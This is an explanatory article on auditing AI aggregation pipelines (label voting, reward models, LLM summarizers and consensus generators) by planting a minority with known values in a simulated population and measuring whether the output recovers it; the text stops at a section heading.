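# Testing AI value-aggregation pipelines with simulated populations that contain a planted minority

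## What the audit tests and why the minority is planted

An aggregation pipeline is a procedure that turns many contributors' judgments or opinions into one output. Developers of AI systems often use one to get a single label for each comment in a content filter, or a single score for each reply from a chatbot in training. Public bodies use one to condense thousands of letters from citizens about a new rule into a few pages. Every pipeline discards something, sometimes including the considered position of a minority. A planted-minority audit measures this loss. The auditor simulates a population of contributors, gives some of them a shared set of values that differs from everyone else's, sends the whole population's answers through the pipeline, and looks for the minority's position in the output.

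*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation (attaching labels to training data), points to research from the Global South in which men's perceptions of street safety failed to capture the risks that women experience. Suppose seven men rate a street as safe and three women rate it as unsafe. If the label is decided by majority vote, the street is recorded as "safe". The finished dataset then doesn't distinguish it from a street that all ten people called safe, and a route planner trained on that dataset will send women down both. The women's view is lost because they are a minority among the raters, even though they are not a minority in the city.

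### Four pipelines

In majority voting, the simplest aggregation method, several annotators label the same item, such as a possibly toxic comment, and the most frequent label wins. Developers then use the winning labels to train or test a classifier. More elaborate methods, such as Dawid and Skene's 1979 model and its descendant MACE, estimate how reliable each annotator is and give reliable annotators more weight. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) point out in *NUTMEG* that these models treat any departure from the consensus as a mistake, so they rate an annotator whose community sees the matter differently as unreliable.

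Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which a contributor reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer pools everyone's choices and fits a reward model, which assigns each reply a score *r* such that the probability of choosing reply A over reply B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. The formula has no term for who is choosing. If 85 people in 100 prefer A, the best fit puts A about 1.7 points above B, and the other 15 affect the scores only by narrowing that gap. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a fairer training method, starts from the observation that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority group's preferences. Recruiting a more varied pool does not fix this by itself, since a reward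 model may fail to account for the diversity of its annotators even when they represent the population well, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes.

In the summarization pipeline, contributors write freely and a large language model (LLM) condenses what they wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task, with up to 300 opinions on a question per input in the main comparison and 1,000 in a closer look at minority views. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that US federal agencies already use LLMs to sort public comments on proposed rules. The pipeline has no voting rule, so unless the prompt specifies how much space a view held by one person in twenty should get, the model's training determines this. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026)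 warns that LLM output tends to overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix of opinions going in.

A consensus statement, unlike a summary, is meant to be a text that people who disagree can all accept. The best-known generator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. A language model reads the members' opinions and writes 16 candidate statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates pair by pair, selects a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The members rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method picks one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that members can then write critiques, which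 are used in another round of generation and selection.

Other designs place the vote at a different stage. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs the model to count the opinions for and against and adopt the majority's side before it writes. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents that each represent one user write the candidate statements. Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method because it can let a slight majority override everyone else, even though the aim is to find common ground.

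Summaries and consensus statements mostly inform public decisions. They also affect how AI systems are built when a developer asks the public how a model should behave and turns the resulting text into instructions or training data.

### Why real data make a poor test

An auditor could take real opinions, pick out the minority and check whether the output contains its view, as most published work on summaries does. But real data don't come with a known correct answer to check the results against.

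Factual questions have an answer key. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) had LLM agents debate benchmark questions and vote, and found a two-to-one split in 39.1% of cases. In about a quarter of those splits the outvoted agent was right, which anyone can verify because the benchmarks list the correct answers. For a question of value, the answer has to be checked against what people actually believe, and a dataset records only what they clicked or wrote. An annotator who calls a joke harmless when four others call it offensive may mean it, may have misread the joke, or may be clicking at random to finish the job. Ivey and colleagues turned to synthetic annotators because true opinions "are not available in real annotated data". Nowak (2026) writes of *AllotNet*, a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out, that without an answer key "any model output is a hypothesis".

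Free text makes this worse. Najera and colleagues gave four LLMs 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models matched human labels about 93 to 96% of the time on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But one model found an average of 137 distinct themes and another found 237, and the models' lists hardly overlapped, partly because they used different words for similar ideas. The model with 137 themes may have dropped a hundred minor arguments, or the model with 237 may have split the same arguments more finely. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows how many arguments the comments contain.

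The minority can also be defined in different ways. A researcher might count people who believe their own view is unusual, texts that are statistically unlike the rest, or whoever is on the smaller side of a yes-or-no question, as Tessler and colleagues did. In DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the self-declared and statistically unusual minorities overlapped by less than 10%. A pipeline could therefore pass under one definition and fail under another with the same opinions and the same output.

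Even with an agreed definition, members of a real minority may differ from other people in how they write, such as by writing less or hedging more. If a summary omits their view, the cause could be their number, their style or the content of the view. Resampling can change the group's share of the data, but it cannot separate the view from the way its holders express it.

Some studies use a minority that is partly found and partly planted. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) takes real comparisons made by people in particular countries and deletes those that agree with a global reward model, which leaves a group that disagrees with the global consensus about 90% of the time. The people are real, but the filtering makes their disagreement sharper. Their true positions remain unknown, because a comparison that survives the filter may still be a misclick.

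### The logic of a known-answer test

When auditors plant a minority in a simulated population, they know the correct answer before they generate the data. Statisticians have long checked their methods this way. They generate data from parameters they have chosen, run the method, and see whether it recovers those parameters. The following invented example applies this idea to values.

The audit starts from a known answer. For example, the developer of a home-care assistant wants to know what it should do when an older person falls, is unhurt, and asks it not to tell the family. The auditor specifies 1,000 simulated contributors. Of these, 850 believe the assistant should tell the family anyway. The other 150 believe it should keep the confidence, because a person of sound mind decides who is told about their body. These 150 are the planted minority cluster, with a cluster share of 15%. The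 fall is a divisive item, meaning one on which the cluster and the majority hold different true positions. All 1,000 agree on other items, such as whether to call an ambulance for someone unconscious. The auditor records all of this, including who belongs to the cluster.

Each simulated contributor produces the kind of input the pipeline takes, whether a label, a choice between two replies, or a paragraph. A short program is enough to generate labels. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, each annotator has their own error rate, which sets how often they answer at random instead of giving their group's true opinion. Generating paragraphs requires a language model with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person.

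The audit runs the pipeline with the same prompt, voting rule and number of annotators per item as in real use, and nothing in the pipeline's settings indicates that a minority cluster exists. Nowak's simulated participants pass through the same software that is meant to serve real ones. If the auditor adds a line asking the summarizer to look out for minority views, the audit tests a different pipeline.

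The auditor compares the output with the written answer. A majority vote of all 1,000 will predictably return "tell the family", so it needs no audit. The comparison is useful when the rule doesn't determine the result, as with a summary, or when contributors see only some of the items. Ivey and colleagues drew five annotations per item from a pool in which one annotator in five belonged to the minority. About a third of the items therefore had no minority annotator (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the minority's view was missing from those items before aggregation began. The auditor has to separate that loss from loss during aggregation. Nowak also cites proofs that no method can recover some planted structure when the signal is too weak.

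The comparison also needs a control, a null population generated in the same way but without the planted cluster. Without this control, a summarizer that ends every summary with "some participants disagreed" would appear to have found the 150 planted participants.

These steps establish whether a pipeline can recover a simulated cluster whose content the auditor knows, but the pipeline may perform differently on real people with the same values. How differently depends on the pipeline. If it counts votes, a vote for confidentiality has the same weight whoever casts it, although the auditor still has to guess how often real people err and how much members of a group differ. If it summarizes text, wording matters, and 150 fluent paragraphs on bodily autonomy from a language model may be far easier to pick up than 150 real replies, some of them a single line about somebody's mother. Simulated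 groups may also misrepresent human ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found that language-model groups reached full agreement much more often than the human groups they were replaying, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) examines whether persona-prompted models represent a population's opinions at all.

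### What researchers have published

Ivey and colleagues have already run nearly all of this audit for votes. They simulated 150 annotators, assigned 80% to a majority and 20% to a minority, and varied how many of the 500 items were divisive, from none to all. As divisive items became more common, majority voting and four statistical models stayed accurate about the majority's labels but became steadily less accurate about the minority's.

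Other simulations fix the size of groups for purposes other than looking for lost values. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) sets 14 majority voters against 6 minority voters to study what happens when some don't vote. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) divides 10,000 simulated items 90 to 10 between two demographic groups to test a sampling method. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) works through an example with 100,000 people whose ages, locations and voting probabilities are specified, so the true vote shares are known exactly. Methods for planting a group in a simulated vote are therefore well tried.

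Nowak's study is the most elaborate known-answer test of a model fitted to people's choices, with 5.6 million simulated sessions and several hidden moral types. The model recovered the overall ranking of seven ethical criteria perfectly but the hidden groups less well, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means chance. Checking only the overall ranking would have missed this, which is a good reason to check the groups separately. The evidence is limited because the model is small and specialized, does not score chatbot replies, and has not been applied to real data. The planted values are also under embargo until August 2030, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the test.

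Published tests of the two text pipelines mostly lack a planted minority. DeliberationBank identified its minorities among real participants. Chooi and colleagues simulated their voters, 100 at a time, from a set of 815 adult personas. Because they had every voter's complete ranking of 100 statements, they could calculate exactly how far a chosen statement fell short of a standard that protects groups of every size. But they used the disagreements the personas happened to produce and did not set the size or content of any group.

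Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, come closer to a known-answer test for text. They gave each LLM agent a listed set of facts and a yes-or-no stance, let the agents discuss for three rounds, and traced what survived. Up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the issue disappeared. However, they planted information across the agents rather than a minority that made up a chosen share of the population, and they studied a discussion among agents, not a tool that condenses people's opinions.

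No published study appears to send one planted population through all four pipelines. The existing results are hard to compare because each study uses its own minority, group sizes and measure of success. The developer of the home-care assistant, deciding whether to collect votes, comparisons or written opinions, would find evidence that each method can lose a minority's views, but almost none on which method would lose the views of the 150 first.

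## Building the simulated population and planting the minority

The question about the fall involved a single item and contributors who never made mistakes. A working audit needs more items, contributors who sometimes answer against their own group, and reasons as well as answers. The example used from here on, also invented, has all three. A developer wants to know how a general-purpose assistant should respond when people ask about decisions involving their ageing parents. The auditor simulates 200 contributors, of whom 170 want the assistant to put the user's own choice first. The other 30 (15%) are the planted cluster. They want the assistant to raise family duty except where there has been abuse, because they believe this duty is not optional. All 200 respond to 40 items, 8 of them divisive, and each contributor gives their group's position 90% of the time.

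An auditor could reasonably have chosen differently on every one of these points, so it helps to know what each setting does.

### Size, content and divisive items

The cluster share is easy to get slightly wrong. If a program gives each of 200 contributors a 15% chance of belonging to the cluster, the cluster has 30 members on average, with a standard deviation of about five. Two runs could then give different results because one had 24 members and the other 37. Fixing the count at 30 and randomizing only which contributors belong removes this problem. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* does this for every attribute in a population. Its rule for shares that don't come to whole numbers of people is to give each group the whole part of its allocation, then give any leftover places to the groups with the largest fractions. With 90 contributors and shares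 of 7%, 15% and 78%, the allocations are 6.3, 13.5 and 70.2, so the one leftover place goes to the 15% group, which ends up with 14.

A minority's headcount matters as well as its share. Thirty people in 200 and 150 in 1,000 are both 15%, and a vote of the whole population treats them alike, but a method that has to estimate what a group wants needs enough members to learn from. Nowak cites practitioners' guidance recommending around 200 respondents per subgroup in choice surveys, nearly seven times the size of the 30-person cluster here. To isolate the effect of share, an auditor should therefore keep the total at 200 and move contributors from one group to the other, then vary the total in a separate run. Small shares deserve more attention than they have had. Ivey and colleagues planted a minority of 20%. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and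 colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find hidden groups in pooled rankings, used shares as small as 6.7%.

The auditor writes the cluster's values as separate propositions, because a pipeline can keep one and lose another. In the running example, the stance is that the assistant should raise what the user owes a parent whenever the user's decision affects that parent. The reason is that people do not take on this duty by agreeing to it and cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The exception is that the assistant should not raise the duty if the parent abused the user. A summary reading "some participants felt that family matters" would keep a weak form of the stance but lose the reason and the exception.

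Some pipelines cannot carry all three. A vote records only which side a contributor took, so a cluster that considers the duty unconditional would vote the same way as one that thinks parents have earned repayment. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) ran into the same limit. It turned countries' scores on traits such as trust and patience into training labels, but kept only whether each score was positive or negative. Two countries with the same pattern of signs therefore got identical labels, and comparing the trained models could not show how far apart the original scores were.

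An exception can show up in votes if some items test it. In the running example, 4 of the 40 items concern a parent who abused the user. Both groups want the assistant to leave duty out of its answers to these, so the items are not divisive, but they reveal whether a pipeline has learned the minority's stance without the exception. The 8 divisive items involve the same value in different situations. In one, a user wants help refusing a sister's request to share their father's care, and in another, a user is weighing a job abroad against living near a frail mother. The remaining 28 items cover matters everyone agrees on, such as warning a parent about scam calls.

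The fewer divisive items there are, the more an average score can hide a failure to represent the minority. With 8 divisive items out of 40, a pipeline that always returns the majority's position still agrees with the planted minority on the other 32. It scores 80% for the minority despite ignoring their position on every divisive item. With 20 divisive items, the same pipeline would score 50%.

### Consistency within the cluster

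Consistency is the probability that a contributor's answer matches their group's position. At 90% consistency, about 27 of the 30 planted contributors give the minority's answer to a divisive item, and so do about 17 of the 170 majority contributors. The minority's answer therefore gets about 44 of the 200 votes (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22), with well over a third of them coming from the majority. Using this vote share to estimate the minority's size would give 22% instead of the actual 15%.

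"Divisive" can mean different things. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* applies the word to questions on which neither position gets more than 65% of the responses. None of the eight items in the running example would qualify, because 78% of the answers are on the majority's side. The cluster would have to grow to about 31% of the population before any did. That definition suits a study of evenly split debates, but it would rule out most small minorities from the start.

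A consistency of 90% can arise in two ways. In the running example, every contributor has an independent 10% chance of slipping on each item. Alternatively, three of the 30 planted contributors could side with the majority every time. The average would be the same, but those three would be mislabeled majority members, and the true size of the cluster would be 27.

Even with fresh slips, the cluster is easy to find for anyone who has the complete answer sheets and knows which items are divisive. On the eight divisive items, a planted contributor gives the minority's answer about seven times, while a majority contributor gives it about once. Assigning everyone with five or more minority answers to the cluster would misplace, on average, fewer than one of the 200 people. If a pipeline receives all the sheets and still misses the cluster, the failure is not due to the input.

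Some researchers leave out slips altogether. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a mathematical study of how voting treats a minority in moral decisions, gives every member of a group identical preferences, though it acknowledges that real groups are less uniform. The simplification suits a proof but can make a method that has to find the group look better than it is. Aledo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people at a time, varying members' rankings of 12 options around a central ranking for each group. They measured the variation by Kendall distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. Their method then estimated the groups' sizes from the pooled totals. With three groups of 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3%, it found the exact sizes when members differed from the central ranking on at most one of the 66 pairs, and came within 0.1 percentage points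 when they differed on up to four. When they differed on up to about a tenth of the pairs, it returned 44.4%, 39.5% and 16.1%.

Each of those results comes from a single simulated population, and in the last case the software reached its four-hour limit before proving its answer was optimal. With two groups, of one third and two thirds, the same amount of scatter did not worsen the result. An auditor should still test at least two levels of consistency, since a pipeline that finds a tight cluster may miss a more scattered one.

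### Opposition, indifference and demographics

In the running example, the majority opposes the cluster. A minority may instead care about a question on which nobody else has a view, such as whether the assistant should mention a parent's religious observances when it helps to plan a move into a care home. Suppose the 170 others each choose an answer by tossing a coin. The minority's answer then gets about 112 of the 200 votes, 85 from the others and 27 from the cluster, and wins about 95% of the time, even though the same 30 people lose every contested vote. If the pipeline collected only five votes per item, the minority's answer would still win about 61% of the time.

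The auditor therefore has to specify what indifferent contributors do. If they skip the item, the cluster alone determines the label. In written opinions, they don't mention the subject, so about 27 texts would mention religious observances and nobody would argue against them. A summarizer could easily drop that as a side issue, even though it would have reported a dispute of the same size. Results for an opposed minority do not apply to an unopposed one, so a thorough auditor plants each kind in a separate run.

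Planted contributors may also share traits other than their values. If all 30 are over 65, a pipeline that balances its sample by age will change their weight without using any information about their views. If the cluster is spread across ages, sexes and religions, no demographic weighting can make it more visible. Research on annotators gives some reason to take the second case seriously. *Who and What?* (2026), which compared the effects of a text's language and an annotator's background, concluded that individual reactions to particular items may account for much of the variation in labels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) built every theoretically possible group of annotators and still found polarization that none of the groups explained.

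In the running example, both groups have the same demographic mix. An auditor can link values to age in two steps, as *Exact Synthetic Populations* suggests, by first generating everyone's age and then assigning group membership within each age band at a chosen rate. The paper's software also keeps each person's attributes consistent, so that no child is retired. Linking values to several characteristics at once is harder because public statistics often give only a separate total for each characteristic. If 20% of a country is over 65 and 30% is devout, an auditor who knows nothing more has to assume that 6% is both, which is too low if older people are more devout than average.

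The table gives the full running example. One of its rules applies only to text. When a majority contributor slips in writing, they take the minority's stance but not its reason or exception, so only the cluster's writing contains those two propositions.

| Setting (invented example) | Value |
|---|---|
| Contributors | 200: 170 majority, 30 planted (15%) |
| Items | 40: 8 divisive, 4 about an abusive parent, 28 on other shared ground |
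| Majority's position | The assistant puts the user's own choice first |
| Planted stance | The assistant raises family duty |
| Planted reason | Such duty is not optional |
| Planted exception | Where there has been abuse |
| Consistency | 90%, with a fresh draw for each contributor and item |
| Slips in text | Majority contributors take the planted stance only; planted contributors take the majority's position |
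| Relation between the groups | Opposed on the divisive items |
| Demographics | Same mix in both groups |
| Expected support for the planted stance, per divisive item | 44 of 200: 27 from the cluster, 17 from slips |

### Three ways to generate contributors

The simplest method needs only a probability distribution for contributors' positions and a rule that turns positions into answers. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, place voters on a plane, where distance stands for disagreement. In their "unbalanced" version, 20% of the voters cluster around (−0.5, −0.5) and 80% around (0.5, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.1. In each of 50 rounds, the program scatters 20 or 40 new alternatives over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Each voter approves the nearest alternative and any other within *f* times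 that distance. With *f* set to 1.5, a voter whose nearest alternative is 0.2 away also approves one at 0.28 but not one at 0.5. With 40 alternatives, raising *f* from 1.5 to 3 increases the average voter's approvals from 2.2 to 7.5. The researchers ran each configuration 1,000 times so that one unusual draw could not decide the outcome.

Several of the earlier settings have a geometric meaning here. The two centres are about 1.4 apart, or 14 standard deviations, so almost no voter is nearer to the other group's centre than to their own. In another version, the centres are only 0.5 apart and the standard deviation is 0.2, so about 11% of each group is nearer to the other centre, which corresponds to a consistency of roughly 89%. Voters keep their positions from round to round, so the same people dissent each time, rather than different people making occasional mistakes.

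This method gives the auditor exact control over the cluster's size, its spread and its distance from everyone else. In the planar version, the auditor does not directly control which items are divisive, because that depends on where the alternatives fall. A label generator like that of Ivey and colleagues sets the proportion of divisive items directly. Neither kind produces reasons for voters' positions, so the method can test votes, rankings and comparisons but not summaries. The data also contain only the irregularities that the auditor thought to include.

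Whatever the model, the auditor should store every individual answer along with the totals. Aledo and colleagues give an example with four options in which the same table of pooled preferences fits two populations. In the first, 90% of people loosely agree and a 10% minority ranks the options in reverse. In the second, the 90% is split into camps of 50% and 40% that disagree about the middle two options. The ranking that best fits the table is the exact opposite of the minority's.

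Text pipelines need persona prompts, and many researchers write these by describing a person's demographics and letting the model infer the opinions. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) used census data this way to simulate 1,000 residents of a Texas county and asked them about a proposed data centre. When GPT-5 played the residents, 20% called the economic effects positive and 80% called them mixed. When Qwen-Max played them, 91% called the effects positive. About 40% of GPT-5's residents distrusted government oversight, compared with almost none of Qwen's. Changing the model was enough to create or remove a sizeable minority, so demographics alone cannot plant a minority with known views, and the prompt has to state the propositions that minority holds.

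Stating them gives the auditor much more control, but not full control. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues point out that a population prompt always mixes the information that the researcher supplies with associations from the model's training, and those associations can override what the researcher supplied. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) tested personas whose stance ran against the stereotype of their group, such as a political liberal who favours more military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards those that fitted the stereotype, and they often expressed the stereotypical view instead. Those models are now old, but if current ones behave similarly, a planted contributor whom the prompt describes as young, secular and single may end up defending the user's freedom to choose.

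Persona prompts also give little control over variety. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 35% of human respondents chose the most common answer to a question about their interest in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also describes sparsely described personas converging on a "typical" response. Thirty planted personas may therefore read as if one person wrote them all. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly address this by asking the model for several distinct perspectives within each demographic group, instead of having one persona speak for the whole group. An auditor can do the same within the planted cluster by giving each contributor different circumstances but the same three propositions.

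Training can replace prompting when the auditor wants values that don't depend on a description in the prompt. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues wrote one bank of scenarios, each with two contrasting replies. For each country, they labelled one reply in each pair as preferred, based on the country's scores, and fine-tuned a small add-on to a language model. The models reproduced the imposed choices even though the test prompts named no country. The study left open whether their answers matched those of people in those countries. The first result matters more for an audit, because the auditor needs to know which values the cluster has but doesn't need them to match a real country's.

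The remaining method keeps real people as the background and simulates only the minority. *PAL* (2024), a framework for learning from people with differing preferences, uses "semi-synthetic" datasets. Its developers added diversity to existing datasets of preferences about texts and images, and chose the number of groups and the number of comparisons per user.

In the running example, an auditor could add 30 simulated contributors to 170 real ones, or take 200 real contributors, choose 30 at random and overwrite their answers on the divisive items. Overwriting preserves habits that simulations tend to leave out, such as skipping questions or giving up halfway. It works well for labels and comparisons, where an answer is a single click. Text is harder, because overwriting would mean rewriting people's paragraphs, and if the auditor adds simulated contributors instead, their generated paragraphs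 may make the cluster conspicuous by style alone.

When the auditor inserts the cluster into real data, the answer key no longer covers anyone outside the cluster. Some of the 170 real contributors may already believe in family duty. If ten do, the planted view has 40 holders, or 20% of the population, and a pipeline that reports 20% is right even though the answer key lists 15%. Insertion therefore works better as a second test than as a first. A developer can begin with a fully simulated population, where the auditor knows everybody's position, using a statistical model for votes and comparisons or persona prompts for text, and move to real data once the pipeline has passed.

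### Control populations

For the null population, the auditor keeps the same 200 biographies and random draws but gives the 30 planted contributors the majority's position. Slips alone then produce about 20 answers in favour of family duty on each divisive item. A pipeline that reports a 10% minority from this population has treated scattered errors as a group. A summarizer working from text may associate ageing parents with obligation and mention duty as something people cannot choose to escape, even though no contributor gave that reason.

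Another control keeps the population the same and changes the labels. The auditor picks 30 of the 200 contributors at random, labels them as the cluster, and measures how well the output fits them compared with everyone else. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how poorly the output can fit a group by chance. A random group contains 4.5 planted contributors on average. If the output fits the real cluster no worse than it fits most of these random groups, the auditor has no evidence that the pipeline disadvantaged its members as a group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* warns against attributing a disagreement to a group when it belongs to no group, and this control guards against that error.

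Swapping the two groups' values separates the effect of a group's size from the effect of its views. In the swapped population, 170 contributors want the assistant to raise family duty and 30 want it to put the user's choice first. A simple vote count should give the mirror image of the original result, and if it doesn't, the software has a bug or a tie-breaking rule that favors one side. A language model may well treat the two populations differently. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) cites earlier findings that models lean towards Western, educated and liberal views even when they play a persona. A summarizer with that leaning might report a minority of 30 that favors personal choice but overlook one of the same size that favors family duty. Without the swap, an auditor would conclude that the pipeline loses any 15% minority, when the loss actually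 depends on what the minority values.

Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues' data already contain a label swap between two countries. The United States scores at or above zero on all six of their traits and Mexico scores below zero on all six, so the two countries' models learned from the same 658 scenarios with every label reversed. Since the texts are identical, their wording cannot explain a difference between the two models.

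To test whether style affects recovery, the auditor rewrites the contributors' texts to be shorter, blunter, less grammatical or more hesitant without changing their propositions, and runs the pipeline again. Swapping the styles of the cluster and the majority is also worthwhile. Atif and colleagues took a related precaution by assigning each persona a communication style at random, regardless of its values. The styles combined high or low persuasiveness with high or low openness to other views. Their simulated conversations still tended to vary in content but repeat the same style, so an auditor who leaves style to the model may give the whole cluster one recognizable style.

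These controls multiply the number of runs, but the runs are cheap. In their data-centre poll, Wu and colleagues put 13 questions to 4,000 simulated residents for $36.20.

### Checking the contributors before the run

A statistical model gives contributors the planted values by construction, but a language model given a persona prompt may not express them. Atif and colleagues created about 1,200 personas from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They assigned each persona a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. The personas then discussed topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers in about 4,000 conversations. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2 to 7% drifted away from them later. Removing demographic details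 from the prompts helped with some models.

If half of the 30 planted contributors failed in this way, the effective cluster share would be 7.5%, and the auditor would blame the pipeline for losing views that those 15 contributors never expressed. The running example should produce fewer failures, because its contributors state three plain propositions instead of arguing from a position on an abstract scale, but the check is still necessary.

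A reader who does not know who belongs to the cluster reads the texts in random order and marks each proposition as present, contradicted or absent. With one open question on a divisive item, the reader should find the stance in about 44 of the 200 texts and the reason and exception in about 27. If the counts fall short, the auditor revises the prompts and regenerates the texts of both groups, because replacing only the planted texts that failed would leave a cluster whose members all write with unusual clarity. The paraphrases need the same check because shortening a text can easily delete the exception.

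Asking contributors the same questions again tests whether their positions are stable. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which every question goes to the model in a separate call with the full persona and no record of earlier answers, so the persona cannot copy them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) provides a human benchmark. When people answered the same survey items twice, ten days apart, they switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Existing kinds of persona running on a Qwen model switched in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases. On a Gemma model, nearly every kind of persona switched less often than people did.

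If each answer independently matches a contributor's position with probability *c*, two answers differ with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*). At the 90% setting this is 18%, close to the rate for the least stable personas on Qwen. The human rate of 8.1% corresponds to a consistency of about 96%, so the running example is noisier than a person who answers twice. Some of the extra noise is reasonable, because the setting also has to represent people who sincerely differ from their group on a particular item.

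An auditor cannot obtain 90% consistency by asking a language model for it. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made the personas on Gemma only slightly less reliable. Making the random draw outside the model is simpler. In the running example, a program randomly selects which items each contributor will slip on, and the prompt then tells the model which position to express. A contributor given the same instruction twice should take the same side both times, so any remaining switching is noise the auditor did not plan.

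The last precaution is to use different models to write the contributors' texts and to aggregate them. *PERSONA* (2024), a test environment for AI systems that serve people with different values, used GPT-4 both to generate the personas' preferences and to evaluate other models against them, which kept the standard of judgement constant. In an audit of a summarizer, sharing a model could make recovery look too easy, because the summarizer would be working with prose much like its own. It could also hide a weakness if the model underplays family duty when writing and misses it when summarizing. An auditor can check for these effects by testing two models in all four combinations of writer and aggregator. If recovery is better in the two runs where the writer and aggregator match, part of the pipeline's apparent success comes from the match. The blind reader should then be a person or a third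 model.

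## Deciding what counts as recovering the minority

Suppose the contributors pass these checks, and a summarizer condenses their 200 paragraphs about one divisive item into a sentence: "Most participants wanted the assistant to respect the user's choice, though some felt that family matters." An auditor could call this a success, because it mentions the minority, or a failure, because no reader would learn that some contributors consider family duty binding. The auditor should define recovery before running the pipeline, since afterwards it is too easy to pick the definition that gives the result they want.

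### Four levels of recovery

"Recovery" can mean four different things, and each needs its own measure.

| Level | Condition for passing | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The output contains the minority's position in some form | For labels, accuracy on divisive items; for text, whether the stance appears |
| Content | The output states the position correctly | Share of the planted propositions that appear |
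| Size | The output gives the position the right amount of support | Stated share minus true share |
| Influence | The output differs from what the pipeline produces without the cluster | Recovery in the planted population minus recovery in the null population |

The sentence about family passes only the presence test. It would also pass the content test if it added that the assistant should raise this duty, that the duty is not optional, and that abuse cancels it. It would still fail the size test if it attributed the view to "one or two participants". A summary with the right stance, reason, exception and number fails the influence test if the pipeline produces much the same text from the null population.

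A pipeline can also fail on presence and pass on influence. In the running example, when contributors compare two replies to a divisive question, 22% pick the one that raises family duty, and a reward model fitted to those choices scores the other reply about 1.27 points higher. In the null population, only 10% pick the duty reply, and the gap is 2.20 points. The cluster has moved the scores, but the other reply still scores higher in both populations, so a chatbot trained on those scores may never mention duty.

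Published measures often merge the levels. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* scored how well summaries of 1,000 opinions represented each contributor on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model scored lower for people who called their own opinion a minority one. The study did not plant this minority, and its single score doesn't show whether the summaries omitted minority opinions, distorted them or gave them too little weight. The scoring guide in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) is more useful to an auditor because a judge using it checks for missing opinions, how common the summary makes each opinion seem, and opinions that no source supports, and scores each separately from 0 to 10.

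### Labels: accuracy on divisive items only

When a pipeline returns one label per item, the auditor calculates each group's accuracy over the divisive items:

accuracy of group *g* = (divisive items on which the output matches *g*'s true position) ÷ (all divisive items)

If the pipeline labels two of the eight divisive items the minority's way, the minority's accuracy is 25% and the majority's is 75%. With two possible labels and a single output, the two figures always add up to 100%, so they measure how the pipeline divides the divisive items between the groups. A model that estimates a separate label for each group, like the one from Ivey and colleagues, can reach 100% for both.

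Accuracy for the minority is hard to interpret when it includes items on which both groups agree. In one experiment with a planted minority, Ivey and colleagues made 20% of the items divisive and reported 92% accuracy for a 30% minority. If that score covers all the items, as their description implies, it could reflect 60% accuracy on the divisive items and 100% on the rest, or 100% on the divisive items and 90% on the rest.

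Groups that agree about most things cause the same problem. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) simulated two groups that rank options by different priorities, with the majority making up between 51% and 95% of the population. It compared what each group got with its proportional share of the pairs of options the groups disagreed on. It expressed the conflict between the groups as an angle, from 0° for identical priorities to 180° for opposite ones. Up to 90°, all five ranking rules it tested gave both groups more than their proportional share. As the angle approached 180°, the minority's result under simple averaging fell towards zero. An audit in which the planted minority disagrees only mildly with the majority will therefore pass rules that would fail if the disagreement were sharp.

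### Text: counting propositions

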